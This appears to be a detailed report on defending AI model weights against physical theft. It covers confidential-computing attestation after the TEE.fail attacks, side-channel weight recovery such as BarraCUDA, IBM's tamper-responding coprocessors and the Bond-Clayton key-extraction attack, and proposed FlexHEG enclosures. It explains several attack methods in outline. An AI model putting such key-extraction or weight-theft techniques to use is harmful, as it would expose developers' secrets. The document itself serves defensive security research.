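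In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates that fixed a physical attack that could run an intruder's code on its security processor, although it considered the attack out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as "defense-in-depth" measures. Memory encryption is harder to fix because it is part of the CPU's circuits. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption in current processors with a microcode update.

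### Proving who has the server

Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic that year. In its technical paper, revised in April, Intel still rates protection against physical loss of confidentiality as "partial" and lists no protection against physical replay, even in the integrity mode. Intel suggests that programmers add random data to sensitive values. Adding it only once just makes the dictionary larger, so they would have to change it on every write, which takes extra memory.

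The main changes have been to attestation. Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is or who can open it. Several schemes now add this information, using an identifier that is unique to each CPU:

| Scheme | TEEs | Who vouches for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | SEV-SNP | AMD, for registered cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | SGX and TDX | The owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager |
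| Proof of Cloud | Several | A group of organizations that keep a shared register |
| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Any organization, for its own machines |

AMD's scheme existed before TEE.fail. Intel proposed its own in response to physical attacks. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, gives a draft format for the endorsements. Proof of Cloud records where a machine is, and may require members to inspect it in person and vote on adding it.

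With TEE Anchor, the organization signs a certificate containing the CPU's identifier. A verifier checks the machine's normal attestation, then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. If a thief extracts the attestation key from a second-hand server, Intel's certificate still links the key to that server's identifier. None of the organization's certificates contain that identifier, so the verifier rejects the forged report. Sakurai measured that TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds.

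None of this helps if the thief works in a data center with approved servers. By attaching an interposer to one of those servers for a few minutes, the thief can steal a key that belongs to an approved identifier, then use it from anywhere. Sakurai treats attackers with access to the organization's own machines as out of scope, much as the chip makers do.

The organization can revoke the server's certificate only after it learns of the theft. Bronk and colleagues' format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, and Intel's software makes the statements valid for five years by default. The draft advises issuers to keep that period short.

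Intel (2026) has also added NVIDIA GPUs to its attestation service, which can now check a CVM and its GPUs in one procedure. This simplifies the key service's work, but a combined check alone probably wouldn't reveal that a GPU was in another computer, because an attacker could still use a forged CPU report as false evidence of the connection.

### Reading weights from a GPU's radio emissions

TEE.fail targets keys, but other researchers have tried to recover the model directly by measuring the hardware as it runs. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because the compute cores work with unencrypted weights.

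In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Companies put such devices in cameras, drones and other products that an attacker can buy and open. Previous attacks on GPUs had recovered only a model's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers.

The researchers attacked a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network whose standard version has roughly 5 million parameters. A GPU can't add up all the products of inputs and weights at once, so it calculates a series of partial sums, each involving one or a few new weights. The GPU's radio emissions vary slightly with the bits in each partial sum.

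An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the emissions would vary over many different inputs, and compare the prediction with the measurements. The right guess gives the best match. After finding one weight, the attacker can calculate the partial sum that includes it and use it to find the next weight.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cores in the GPU | 128 | 1,024 |
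| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to record emissions | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line up the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time to find each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

These times are for one input at a time. When the Orin Nano processed 16 inputs together, recording and lining up took five days.

Horvath and colleagues recovered weights and biases (constants that a network adds to its sums) from two common kinds of layer. Recovering 5 million weights at five minutes each would take one computer about 48 years, but the work is easy to divide among many computers. The researchers conclude that well-resourced attackers could copy models of moderate size. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

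At the same rate, a model with one trillion parameters would take about 9.5 million years, or 950 years with 10,000 computers. Faster analysis would shorten this, but the attacker also has to know the model's architecture and study an identical device first. The inputs to each layer depend on the weights of the layers before it, so mistakes in early layers could spoil the results for later ones. A large model also runs on several much bigger GPUs, which process many users' requests at once.

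Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, survey other attacks of this kind:

| Attack | What the attacker measures | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | Use of a CPU's cache, by a program on the same machine | Mainly the architecture |
| Leaky DNN | Delays when a shared GPU switches between users | Architecture, including layer sizes |
| DeepTheft | A CPU's power use | Architecture |
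| NNLeak | An AI accelerator's power use | The full model |

NNLeak is the most complete of these, and Mohammadi and colleagues present it as proof that such attacks are feasible on accelerators. Most of their examples involve convolutional networks, which mainly process images. They list threats to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, as future research.

Weights can also leak through encrypted memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from ciphertexts. Copying weights exactly with a dictionary would be difficult for the reason given above, but an attacker may not need every bit of every weight to obtain a useful model.

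Computing on encrypted weights might not solve the problem either. In the talk *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, Ganji (2025) warned that someone who measures the chip might still be able to extract the weights. Ganji added that the right cryptographic methods can stop even physical attacks, but they require considerable extra computation.

No attack in these sources copied the weights of a large language model from a data-center GPU. TEE.fail is a more serious threat than BarraCUDA because it targets a key, which is far smaller than a model. It can obtain a key that can be used to get all the weights in about the time BarraCUDA takes to find one.

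### What a root of trust leaves open

Even a flawless root of trust would not have detected TEE.fail, because the CPU's firmware was genuine and the interposer changed neither the firmware nor its hashes.

A different design could have protected the attestation key. Intel's signing program kept its working data in ordinary server memory, where the interposer could record the ciphertexts. Caliptra signs with a key that stays in circuits on the chip, so an interposer on the memory modules can't record data from the signing. But this protects only the root of trust's own keys. Software in a CVM still uses external memory and remains exposed, as the attack on OpenSSL showed.

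Some attacks exploit a flawed root of trust. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack uses only software, so a sealed box around the server would not have stopped it. The attackers first used a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware to run their own code there. They then read the secret through a second flaw, in the access controls on the chip's fuses.

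The table shows which defense each kind of attack calls for.

| Attack | Would a sound root of trust stop it? | Could a sealed enclosure stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer steals the attestation key | Yes, if the key never leaves the chip | Yes, if it covers the CPU's memory |
| Interposer reads secrets of software in a CVM | No | Yes, if it covers the CPU's memory |
| Probe records a GPU's radio emissions | No | Yes, if it keeps probes away and blocks the signals |
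| Attacker measures power use from outside | No | Only if it also smooths the power supply |
| Another user's program measures timing | No | No, so the developer shouldn't share the machine |
| Software extracts a secret from the chip | Yes | No |

An enclosure around only the GPU would leave the CPU's memory exposed, and with it the keys that unlock the weights. The enclosure must also detect intrusions while the server is off, because a thief could install an interposer then and wait for the machine to restart.

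Sealing the developer's own servers isn't enough if the key service accepts other machines. A thief can buy an unsealed Intel server, extract its attestation key and send the service a forged report. The service must therefore keep a list of the CPUs inside the sealed enclosures and release the weight key only to them. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list, limited to CPUs in places known to be physically secure.

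## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors: enclosures that erase keys when opened

Banks have used sealed hardware for decades to protect keys from people with physical access to the machine. IBM's cryptographic coprocessors are the longest-running commercial example. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) traces the work to Abyss, a research project begun in the 1980s on tamper-responding hardware to protect against software piracy. Weight theft is similar to piracy because the thief may be operating the machine that runs the model.

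The IBM 4758 went on sale in August 1997. It is a card that fits a server's PCI slot and contains a small computer with a 66 MHz processor, 4 MB of working memory, encryption circuits and 8.5 kB of battery-backed memory for secrets. Banks keep the keys for their cash machines in such cards. The line has continued to the 4770, which IBM (2023) also calls the CEX8S and supplies for its z16 mainframe.

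### From lid switches to meshes

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages from 2001, includes a short history of these enclosures. The first security modules were processors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. An attacker could drill through the lid instead, so makers added light sensors and tilt detectors.

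Later, makers embedded the electronics in epoxy resin, expecting that someone would notice if an attacker drilled into it. But an attacker who had a few minutes alone with the device could scrape the resin away with a knife and attach a probe to the processor's wires.

IBM's µABYSS system had thin nichrome wire wound around its electronics and embedded in resin. Anyone who cut into the resin broke the wire, and the device erased its keys. The 4758 has a finer and less visible version of the same barrier.

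### A mesh, a battery and a switch

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain how IBM builds the package:

1. IBM wraps the circuit board in flexible sheets that contain a mesh of conducting lines, much like wrapping a gift. The 4758 has four overlapping zigzag patterns.
2. A thin, flat cable leaves the package between the folds, because an ordinary connector would need a hole in the mesh.
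3. IBM embeds the package in resin. The conductors aren't metal, and they closely resemble both the sheets and the resin. An attacker therefore has trouble finding them and can hardly remove the resin without damaging them.
4. A grounded metal shield around the outside reduces the radio emissions that an attacker could measure.

A circuit inside the package continuously measures the mesh and treats a cut line, a short circuit between two lines or layers, or a change in a line's conductivity as an intrusion. The circuit also has to work when the card has no external power, for example in a warehouse. It then runs on the same battery that maintains the secret memory, so an intruder can't disconnect it without losing the keys.

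The card keeps its secrets in static RAM, which needs constant power to hold its contents. When the circuit detects an intrusion, it connects the memory's power line to ground. It also disconnects the memory's data, address and control lines, because current through them could keep the memory powered. The card's processor stops and does not take part in the erasure, because Dyer and colleagues found software too slow and unreliable.

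The card also has 2 MB of flash and read-only memory, far more than its 8.5 kB of battery-backed memory. Flash keeps its contents without power, and no tamper-responding device is guaranteed to have enough power to erase it. The card therefore encrypts sensitive data before storing it in flash and keeps the key in the battery-backed memory. A thief who opens the card can read the flash but finds only ciphertext. The same method works for a weight file of any size, as long as the file stays encrypted outside the enclosure.

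An opened card may still run its software, but it has lost the private key that proves its identity. A remote key service that requires a signature from that key would not send the card anything.

Dyer and colleagues report that heat was hard to remove from the sealed package and that this limited the speed of the parts inside. An AI accelerator produces far more heat than their 486 processor.

### Why the erasure has to win a race

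The circuit must erase the keys before an intruder can disable it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, gives a response time of around a millisecond for active sensing. That is fast enough against a drill or a knife, but the jet from a shaped charge, an attack included in Weingart's survey, would travel more than seven meters in that time.

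The layers of mesh give the circuit more opportunities to react. An attacker has only a small chance of getting through each layer undetected, and the layers already passed may still be active. An attacker who needs to get past four layers, with a 10% chance at each, would succeed once in 10,000 attempts if the chances were independent. (These odds are only an illustration, and a method that works on one layer may well work on the next.)

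An attacker can also try to make the erasure fail by cooling the memory. Below about -20°C, static RAM can keep its contents for many minutes, even with its power line connected to ground. An attacker could freeze the card before cutting through the mesh, and the keys would remain in memory even though the alarm went off in time. To prevent this, the 4758 erases its keys as soon as it gets too cold, while erasure still works.

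The table lists the conditions that the card guards against.

| Condition | Danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the mesh | A probe may reach the board | Erases the keys |
| Cold | Memory keeps its contents without power | Erases the keys |
| Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays | Memory keeps its contents, and circuits may fail | Erases the keys |
| Heat above the operating limit | The processor makes errors | Stops the processor |
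| Heat above the storage limit | Permanent damage | Erases the keys |
| Supply voltage too high | The processor makes errors | Erases the keys |
| Supply voltage too low | The processor makes errors | Stops the processor and changes to the battery if necessary |
| Irregular clock signal | The processor skips or corrupts steps | Corrects the signal |

A memory cell that holds the same bit for years can retain an imprint of it even after losing power, and no sensor detects this. Devices can prevent such imprints by regularly moving or changing the stored values, and Smith and Weingart designed the 4758's software with this problem in mind.

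### False alarms

The card erases its keys before an intrusion can be confirmed, so cold storage or a badly handled battery change can destroy them too. Because IBM gives each card its identity at the factory, the card must stay within the safe temperature range throughout shipping. OpenTitan's Earl Grey, by comparison, keeps its root key after an alarm and can restart.

Smith and Weingart decided against having IBM ship cards without keys for customers to initialize, because someone might open and alter a card on the way to the customer, before it had any keys to erase. They doubted that even trained analysts could always recognize a card that a skilled attacker had put back together.

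The same doubt makes it risky to reuse a card after a false alarm. An unmodified card that got too cold and a card that an attacker modified have both lost their keys, so any procedure for reviving the first could also return the second to service with a new, genuine identity. An AI developer with thousands of sealed servers would have to either accept that risk or discard expensive hardware after every false alarm.

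### What Level 4 requires

FIPS 140-3 took effect in September 2019. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The table is based on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and on AMD's *Physical Security*.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows signs of tampering |
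| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; detection and response for covers and doors; protection against probing through openings; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or tests that show they do no harm |
| 4 | Detection and response for the entire enclosure; active protection against abnormal operating conditions; protection against fault injection |

Two versions of the 4758 show the difference between Levels 3 and 4. The original Model 1 received the world's first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, under the earlier standard FIPS 140-1. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) describes how the team earned it. IBM then introduced Model 13, which received Level 3 and was the same except that its alarm depended mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a mesh (IBM 1999). Lifting the cover sets off the alarm in both models,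 but only Model 1 has a mesh to detect drilling through the side.

A certificate covers one firmware version of a module in one configuration (808bits, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it*, 2026). The laboratory doesn't examine the application that uses the module, the rules on who may give it commands, or the people who manage its keys.

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for a version of the IBM 4770, applies only when the card runs in its approved "FIPS mode", and it lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. In FIPS 140-2, the version of the standard that NIST used for this card, that heading covered attacks such as power analysis, so the Level 4 rating doesn't show how well the card resists them.

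Outsiders can't fill this gap by studying the design. IBM's researchers published the principles of the 4758, but Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper protection in current Level 4 devices, which they attribute to the common practice of keeping hardware security details secret. Nobody has publicly broken these devices' enclosures. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best ones, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A Level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that a device can resist a thief with ordinary tools, but weaker evidence that it can resist a state laboratory.

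### Level 4 certificates after September 2026

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, all from IBM or a smaller company, Private Machines. That count is now out of date because NIST was due to move all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list on September 21, 2026 (Ivezic 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, published that day).

The 4770's certificate had that expiry date. NIST had already retired the Level 4 certificates for two earlier IBM cards, *Certificate #3410* for the 4768 and *Certificate #4079* for the 4769. According to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, the certificate for Private Machines' device was due to expire on May 23, 2026. The ENFORCER R1 is a stand-alone box that manages keys for other machines, much like the key service in a system that protects weights.

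Any Level 4 certificate that is now active must have been issued under FIPS 140-3. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists Private Machines' successor module, the ENFORCER R2, as awaiting review under that standard in September 2025, but doesn't give its level.

These expiry dates come from the change of standard, not from any flaw found in the enclosures. But US agencies shouldn't include modules with historical certificates in new purchases, and a developer who wants current evidence of Level 4 protection needs a module certified under the new standard.

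### The attack that left the mesh alone

In November 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge published a way to steal keys from a 4758 without damaging its enclosure. The 4758 was running the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), IBM's software for banks. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* (Clayton and Bond, 2003) gives the details. They were after a key that would let a thief calculate any customer's PIN using only the account number on the front of their bank card.

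Banks split such a key into parts to try to keep any one employee from learning it. Each security officer types one part into the 4758, which combines the parts with XOR. The officers would all have to cooperate to learn the whole key.

But one officer could still change the key in a known way. Here is a small version with four-bit numbers:

```
honest parts:           1010 XOR 0110 = 1100
second part changed:    1010 XOR 0111 = 1101
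```

The dishonest officer doesn't know 1010, and so doesn't know either result, but does know that the results differ only in the last bit. By repeating this, the officer could make the card create 16,384 unknown keys that differed in known ways, so that finding any one would reveal the rest.

The keys were of the old DES type, with 2^56 possible values. Bond and Clayton used a $995 programmable circuit board that could test 33 million keys per second:

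| Search | Time |
|---|---|
| Try every possible key | 69 years |
| Find one particular key, on average | 35 years |
| Find any one of 16,384 keys, on average | 37 hours |

Their actual searches took between 5 and 37 hours. The attack needed two searches because the first key was only a step toward the second, which had permission to export other keys. The CCA would release a bank's valuable keys only in encrypted form, under an export key that was supposed to be secret. Bond and Clayton made the card use an export key they could work out, so they could decrypt whatever it released.

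The attacker needed about 20 minutes with the card and one person's permission to combine key parts, and could then run the searches elsewhere. This mattered because a bank's first audit usually took place within three days, while a search on an ordinary PC would have taken about 20 days.

The mesh and sensors worked correctly throughout, but they had nothing to detect because the card was carrying out commands that its software allowed. The keys stayed in its memory after the thief copied them. Clayton and Bond point out that unauthorized reading of data is much harder to find in an audit than unauthorized changes. The same is true of weights, since the developer still has the model after a thief copies it.

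The Level 4 certificate had not covered the CCA. IBM's (1998) security policy for the 4758 defined the certified module as the hardware and Miniboot, the software that starts the card and controls what it loads. Application developers had to get their own software evaluated. Finextra's *students crack bank security systems* made the same distinction when it reported the attack.

IBM released a corrected version of the CCA in February 2002. According to the University of Cambridge pages, an officer who checks a finished key could no longer change it, and the software stopped accepting several conversions between weak and strong keys. The attack no longer works. The new version also fixed other programming errors, which Bond and Clayton presumed were found because the publicity made people examine the code more closely.

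Suppose an AI developer keeps the key for a weight file in a module like this. If the module has a command that encrypts the weight key under any public key the caller supplies, an employee with permission to use the command can supply their own public key and decrypt the result. To prevent this, the module itself must check the attestation evidence of the machine that will receive the key and refuse if the evidence is missing. It must also require several people to approve changes to that check, and this rule must hold for every command. In the CCA, each officer's part of the key was secret, but a different use of the same command made splitting the key pointless.

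### Keys made from the mesh itself

A battery-backed module must store its key and monitor the enclosure for as long as the key exists. Another design uses the mesh as a physically unclonable function. Each time the module starts, a circuit measures the electrical properties of the mesh's lines and calculates the key from them.

The measurements vary slightly with temperature and age, so the circuit needs a method of error correction that ignores small differences. The following readings are made up:

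```
at the factory:     41  58  37  62    key A
next start:         41  59  37  62    key A, after correction
after drilling:     41  12   0  62    not key A
```

If a thief drills through the enclosure while the device is off, the damage changes the readings and the device can't recover key A, so any data it encrypted with that key stays unreadable. The designer has to correct enough error in the readings that an ordinary change in temperature doesn't lock out the owner, but not so much that the device can still recover the key after damage from a very fine drill.

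Petrie and Aarne see the lack of a battery as the design's main advantage over active sensing. This should also make shipping easier, because a cold warehouse can't trigger an erasure in a device that is off. The mesh still has to give the same readings when it warms up, though. The design also protects against someone who scans the device while it is off, since no key is stored in it.

The main limitation is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, while active sensing responds in about a millisecond. If a thief drills into a running server, the damage to the mesh will prevent the server from restarting, but it won't erase the weights or keys from working memory. The enclosure therefore still needs sensors that can trigger an erasure while the machine is on.

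Such sensors could run on the server's normal power supply, with the mesh-derived key protecting the device when the power is off. The designer could then leave out the permanent battery but would still need a small energy reserve, such as a capacitor. Otherwise, an intruder could cool the memory, cut the power and open the enclosure before the contents faded.

A device can also detect intrusions by measuring radio waves rather than the mesh. A transmitter and receiver inside the enclosure record how the waves travel through it, and a foreign object changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that detected intrusions this way, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes, so it was still unknown whether it could detect plastic or ceramic tools.

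A key that comes from the mesh is also exposed while the circuit calculates it, because the measurements pass through wires and registers that an attacker with microscopic needles or a laser might be able to read. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing those wires and registers where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh. Some physically unclonable functions can produce many different keys, which avoids reading the same secret repeatedly. But that doesn't help with stored data, because the device needs the same key each time it decrypts a given file.

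## Proposed tamper-responding enclosures for AI accelerators

IBM's sealed cards can guard the key to a weight file, but a server has to decrypt the weights outside the card to use them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", which seals the AI accelerators themselves together with an auditable processor that controls what enters and leaves. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

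Preventing theft is one of FlexHEG's aims, but the main one is to let governments and companies prove how they use AI chips without revealing anything else about their models. For example, a state could show that it had trained no model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Since the owner of the chips might want to cheat, the enclosure has to withstand an attacker who has the machine in their own building. A developer faces the same threat when it runs its model on somebody else's servers.

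### An auditable processor inside the seal

In a FlexHEG device, the enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and a *guarantee processor*, which ideally sits on the only path for data in and out. The processor's design would be open source, so that rival governments could all check it for backdoors. Petrie and colleagues suggest basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra. The processor can encrypt whatever the chip sends out so that only the intended recipient can read it.

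A developer could encrypt a model so that only particular FlexHEG devices can decrypt it. Customers could then run the model privately in their own data centers but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

Petrie and Aarne, whose technical study is the second part of the same series, describe how several devices would exchange data securely. Each guarantee processor creates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to every approved recipient, so all of its recipients share the same key. A thief who breaks into one device and extracts its keys can therefore also read what its senders transmit to other devices, which can expose more of the model than the breached device's own share.

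Petrie and Aarne write that getting around licensing rules might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, while a single compromised device might be enough to leak the weights. Inspectors have a good chance of noticing tampering with thousands of devices, so tamper-evident enclosures are sufficient for verifying compliance with a treaty. To protect weights, an enclosure has to respond before the thief can copy them.

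### Where to put the boundary

The enclosure could surround a single chip or a whole rack. The table compares four enclosure sizes for NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Each of its compute trays has two boards, each with two GPUs and a CPU.

| Boundary | Exposed outside | What needs encryption | How heat leaves | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | CPU, its memory and all links | Everything that enters or leaves the package | Through a thin layer under the cooler, or by coolant through the wall | Replace the package |
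| Board | Links to other boards | NVLink and network traffic | By air or liquid through the wall | Replace the board |
| Tray | Cables to the NVLink switches and the network | NVLink and network traffic | By air or liquid through the wall | Replace the tray or open it |
| Rack | Cables to other racks and storage | Network and storage traffic | By liquid through the wall | Work around failed parts or open the rack |

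In this rack, a seal around each board would already keep interposers away from the CPU's memory.

A larger boundary also reduces the amount of encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work as a share of an H100's computing power:

```
share = bytes per second × 75 operations per byte
        / (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second)
```

This gives about 0.5% for PCIe traffic, 3% for NVLink, and 11% for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which carries about 3 terabytes per second. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could do better. HBM is inside all four boundaries, so a designer might decide not to encrypt it, but unencrypted weights are harder to erase in an emergency.

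Tampering with the logic inside a chip-sized enclosure would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. The manufacturer can also seal the chip early in the supply chain, before many people have handled it. But changing the chip itself is slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add the changes to all leading designs, and roughly another three to four before older chips stopped being useful for frontier development. A developer that only wants to protect weights doesn't have to wait for older chips to become obsolete, because it can run its best model only on sealed machines.

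A tray or rack enclosure would be faster to design than one that seals individual chips, and it could fit around existing hardware. However, its larger surface leaves more room for flaws, and an intruder who gets through reaches many GPUs at once. Designers could use both, so that the outer enclosure keeps an attacker's tools away from the sealed chips.

### Cooling a sealed accelerator

Heat limited the speed of the parts in the IBM 4758, even though the card's PCI slot supplies at most 25 watts. NVIDIA's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, 48 times as much. At that rate, the GPUs in a 72-GPU rack produce about 86 kilowatts, and the CPUs and switches add more.

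Suppose a tamper-detecting layer between a chip and its cooler adds 0.025°C for every watt of heat passing through it (an assumed value). A 25-watt card would run about 0.6°C hotter, which hardly matters, but a 1,200-watt GPU would run 30°C hotter, and its operator would have to slow it down or supply much colder water. Petrie and Aarne therefore specify that a layer in this position must be very thin and conduct heat very well.

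The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let the heat out through the wall. Air cooling requires holes in the wall, and an attacker could insert a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metallized foam so that there is no straight path to the electronics. Radio sensors would record the foam's exact shape and detect any change in it.

Liquid cooling suits a sealed box better. Pipes could pass through the wall, with a similar barrier that lets liquid through. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would cross the boundary. The closed loop would presumably need a pump inside the box, where nobody could reach it if it failed.

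### What happens when a part fails

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed, but AI hardware fails too often for this to be easy. They cite Meta's training of the Llama 3 language model on 16,000 H100 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

At that rate, a single GPU would have a failure about every six and a half years, a tray of four every 20 months, and a rack of 72 every 33 days. Some of these failures might need only a restart, and newer hardware may be more or less reliable. But if every failure were permanent, a sealed rack would lose about 33 of its 72 GPUs in four years.

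One solution is to include spare accelerators. This works best in a rack like the NVL72, where all GPUs connect to central switches. Google's TPUs are connected in a grid, so one failed device complicates the routes between the others.

The other solution is to let authorized people open the enclosure. *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches*, a forum post, raises the objection that if the box opens only with a valid key, a fault in the electronics that check the key, or in their power supply, will also lock out the repair crew. The operator also needs to erase the weights before a repair and certify the machine again afterwards, which carries the same risk as reviving an IBM card after a false alarm.

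### Erasing weights as well as keys

When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure has to make all the copies of the weights inside it unreadable, along with the keys that could unlock or request more copies. In a server with NVIDIA's confidential computing, that includes the following:

| Secret | Where it is | How to make it unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | HBM, unencrypted | Overwrite them |
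| Weights during loading, and their data key | The CPU's encrypted memory | Discard the CPU's memory key |
| Keys for the links between devices | The processors' working memory | Erase them |
| The GPU's attestation key | Permanent storage on the chip | Destroy the stored bits, if the chip allows it |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes the longest to erase. An H100 has 80 GB of it, so overwriting it all at 3 terabytes per second takes at least 27 milliseconds, while the sensors respond in about one. The GPU has to stay powered and working during that time. If the thief cuts the power first, the enclosure needs enough stored energy to finish the overwrite, because the memory may not lose its contents immediately, especially if the thief has cooled it.

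Encrypting HBM would solve most of this. The GPU would keep a temporary 32-byte key on the chip, and erasing it would make all 80 GB unreadable at once. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the encryption would take an extra 11% of computing power. Small amounts of unencrypted data would remain in the compute cores, but not a whole model.

An enclosure added to an existing GPU can't erase the GPU's attestation key by cutting the power, because that key is stored permanently. The developer could give the enclosure a second key in battery-backed memory and have the key service require signatures from both keys. Opening the enclosure would then erase the second key, and the GPU's key alone would not be enough to obtain the weights.

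The rest of the cluster also needs a way to detect the intrusion. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a message that all is well, and that the operator investigate any device that stops sending it. The other devices should also change their session keys, because the thief may have extracted the old ones.

### Disabling the chip

FlexHEG can also make the accelerator permanently unusable after an intrusion. This prevents the owner from removing the guarantee processor and then using the chip for forbidden work. Disabling the chip does little against weight theft, because the thief can run stolen weights on any suitable hardware. A disabled chip might also leave readable weights in its memory for a short time, so the system has to erase them before it disables the chip.

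Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip. A circuit could set one-time-programmable bits throughout the chip so that it no longer works, but only the chip's designer can add these bits. Stored electrical charge could damage the chip with excessive voltage, which would also work on existing designs. A third method is to encrypt firmware that the chip needs and erase the key. This is weaker against a state, because one leaked copy of the firmware would make all the disabled chips usable again. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports a researcher's 2025 attempts to physically destroy GPUs, which had mixed results and left safety and legal problems to solve.

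### False alarms in a cluster of 16,000

Take a cluster as large as the one that trained Llama 3 and assume that each enclosure has one false alarm every 100 years. This rate is invented for the example. It leads to the following results:

| | One accelerator per enclosure | 72 accelerators per enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosures | 16,000 | About 222 |
| False alarms per year | 160 | About 2 |
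| Accelerators affected per year | 160 | 160 |

A false alarm does limited damage if the enclosures only erase keys and memory. Separate enclosures would cause a false alarm every two to three days, compared with the eight or nine interruptions a day in the Llama 3 training run. Operators already know how to restart from a saved copy of the model.

If the enclosures disable their accelerators, or the developer discards them because it can't rule out tampering, the cluster loses 1% of its accelerators every year, or 4% over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally consider a cost increase of 1 to 2% significant but might accept 5% to satisfy a regulation.

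The example also assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice, a cooling failure could heat thousands of accelerators at once and trigger all their enclosures. The forum post points out that an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose. If the company had to replace the whole data center five times, its executives would probably give up on tamper protection. Less sensitive enclosures would avoid these false alarms but let intruders do more without triggering a response.

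A designer can reduce the problem by matching the response to the strength of the evidence of tampering, as IBM did in the 4758. An accelerator could pause when it detects heat, erase its memory if the heat continues, and disable itself only after clear damage to the enclosure.

Petrie and colleagues also want to keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a bug in that processor's software could let an intruder disable a whole cluster over the network.

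### Prototypes and companies

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. In its list of the most important priorities, a tamper-proof "secure weight module" came eighth and confidential computing came fourth.

TamperSec develops enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a company recruitment post, jonathan h claims that its product prevents modifications to AI chips even at nanometer scale, and that this stops attackers from stealing weights or disabling controls on the chip. The job descriptions mention sensor layers and conductive traces, so the design probably resembles the meshes around IBM's cards. No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of the enclosure, and no public evidence shows how it performs under the heat of a modern GPU.

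*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) proposes protecting whole computers by using radio waves to detect intrusions. The paper argues that existing methods are difficult to extend to a complete server case because aging and environmental changes make them less reliable. It also criticizes IBM's approach, which involves many intricate manufacturing steps, as costly and inflexible. An AI developer might need thousands of enclosures, and would have to redesign them whenever the accelerators changed shape.

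In *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million for work on enclosures and other hardware controls. It asked for enclosures that fit leading NVIDIA GPUs without slowing them down much, listed cooling, maintenance and the size of the boundary as open design questions, and wanted outside experts to attack the prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full FlexHEG program would cost $10 million to $100 million. As a first step, they recommend a tamper-evident enclosure that operators could deploy within one to three years, because they expect companies to develop stronger weight protection on their own.

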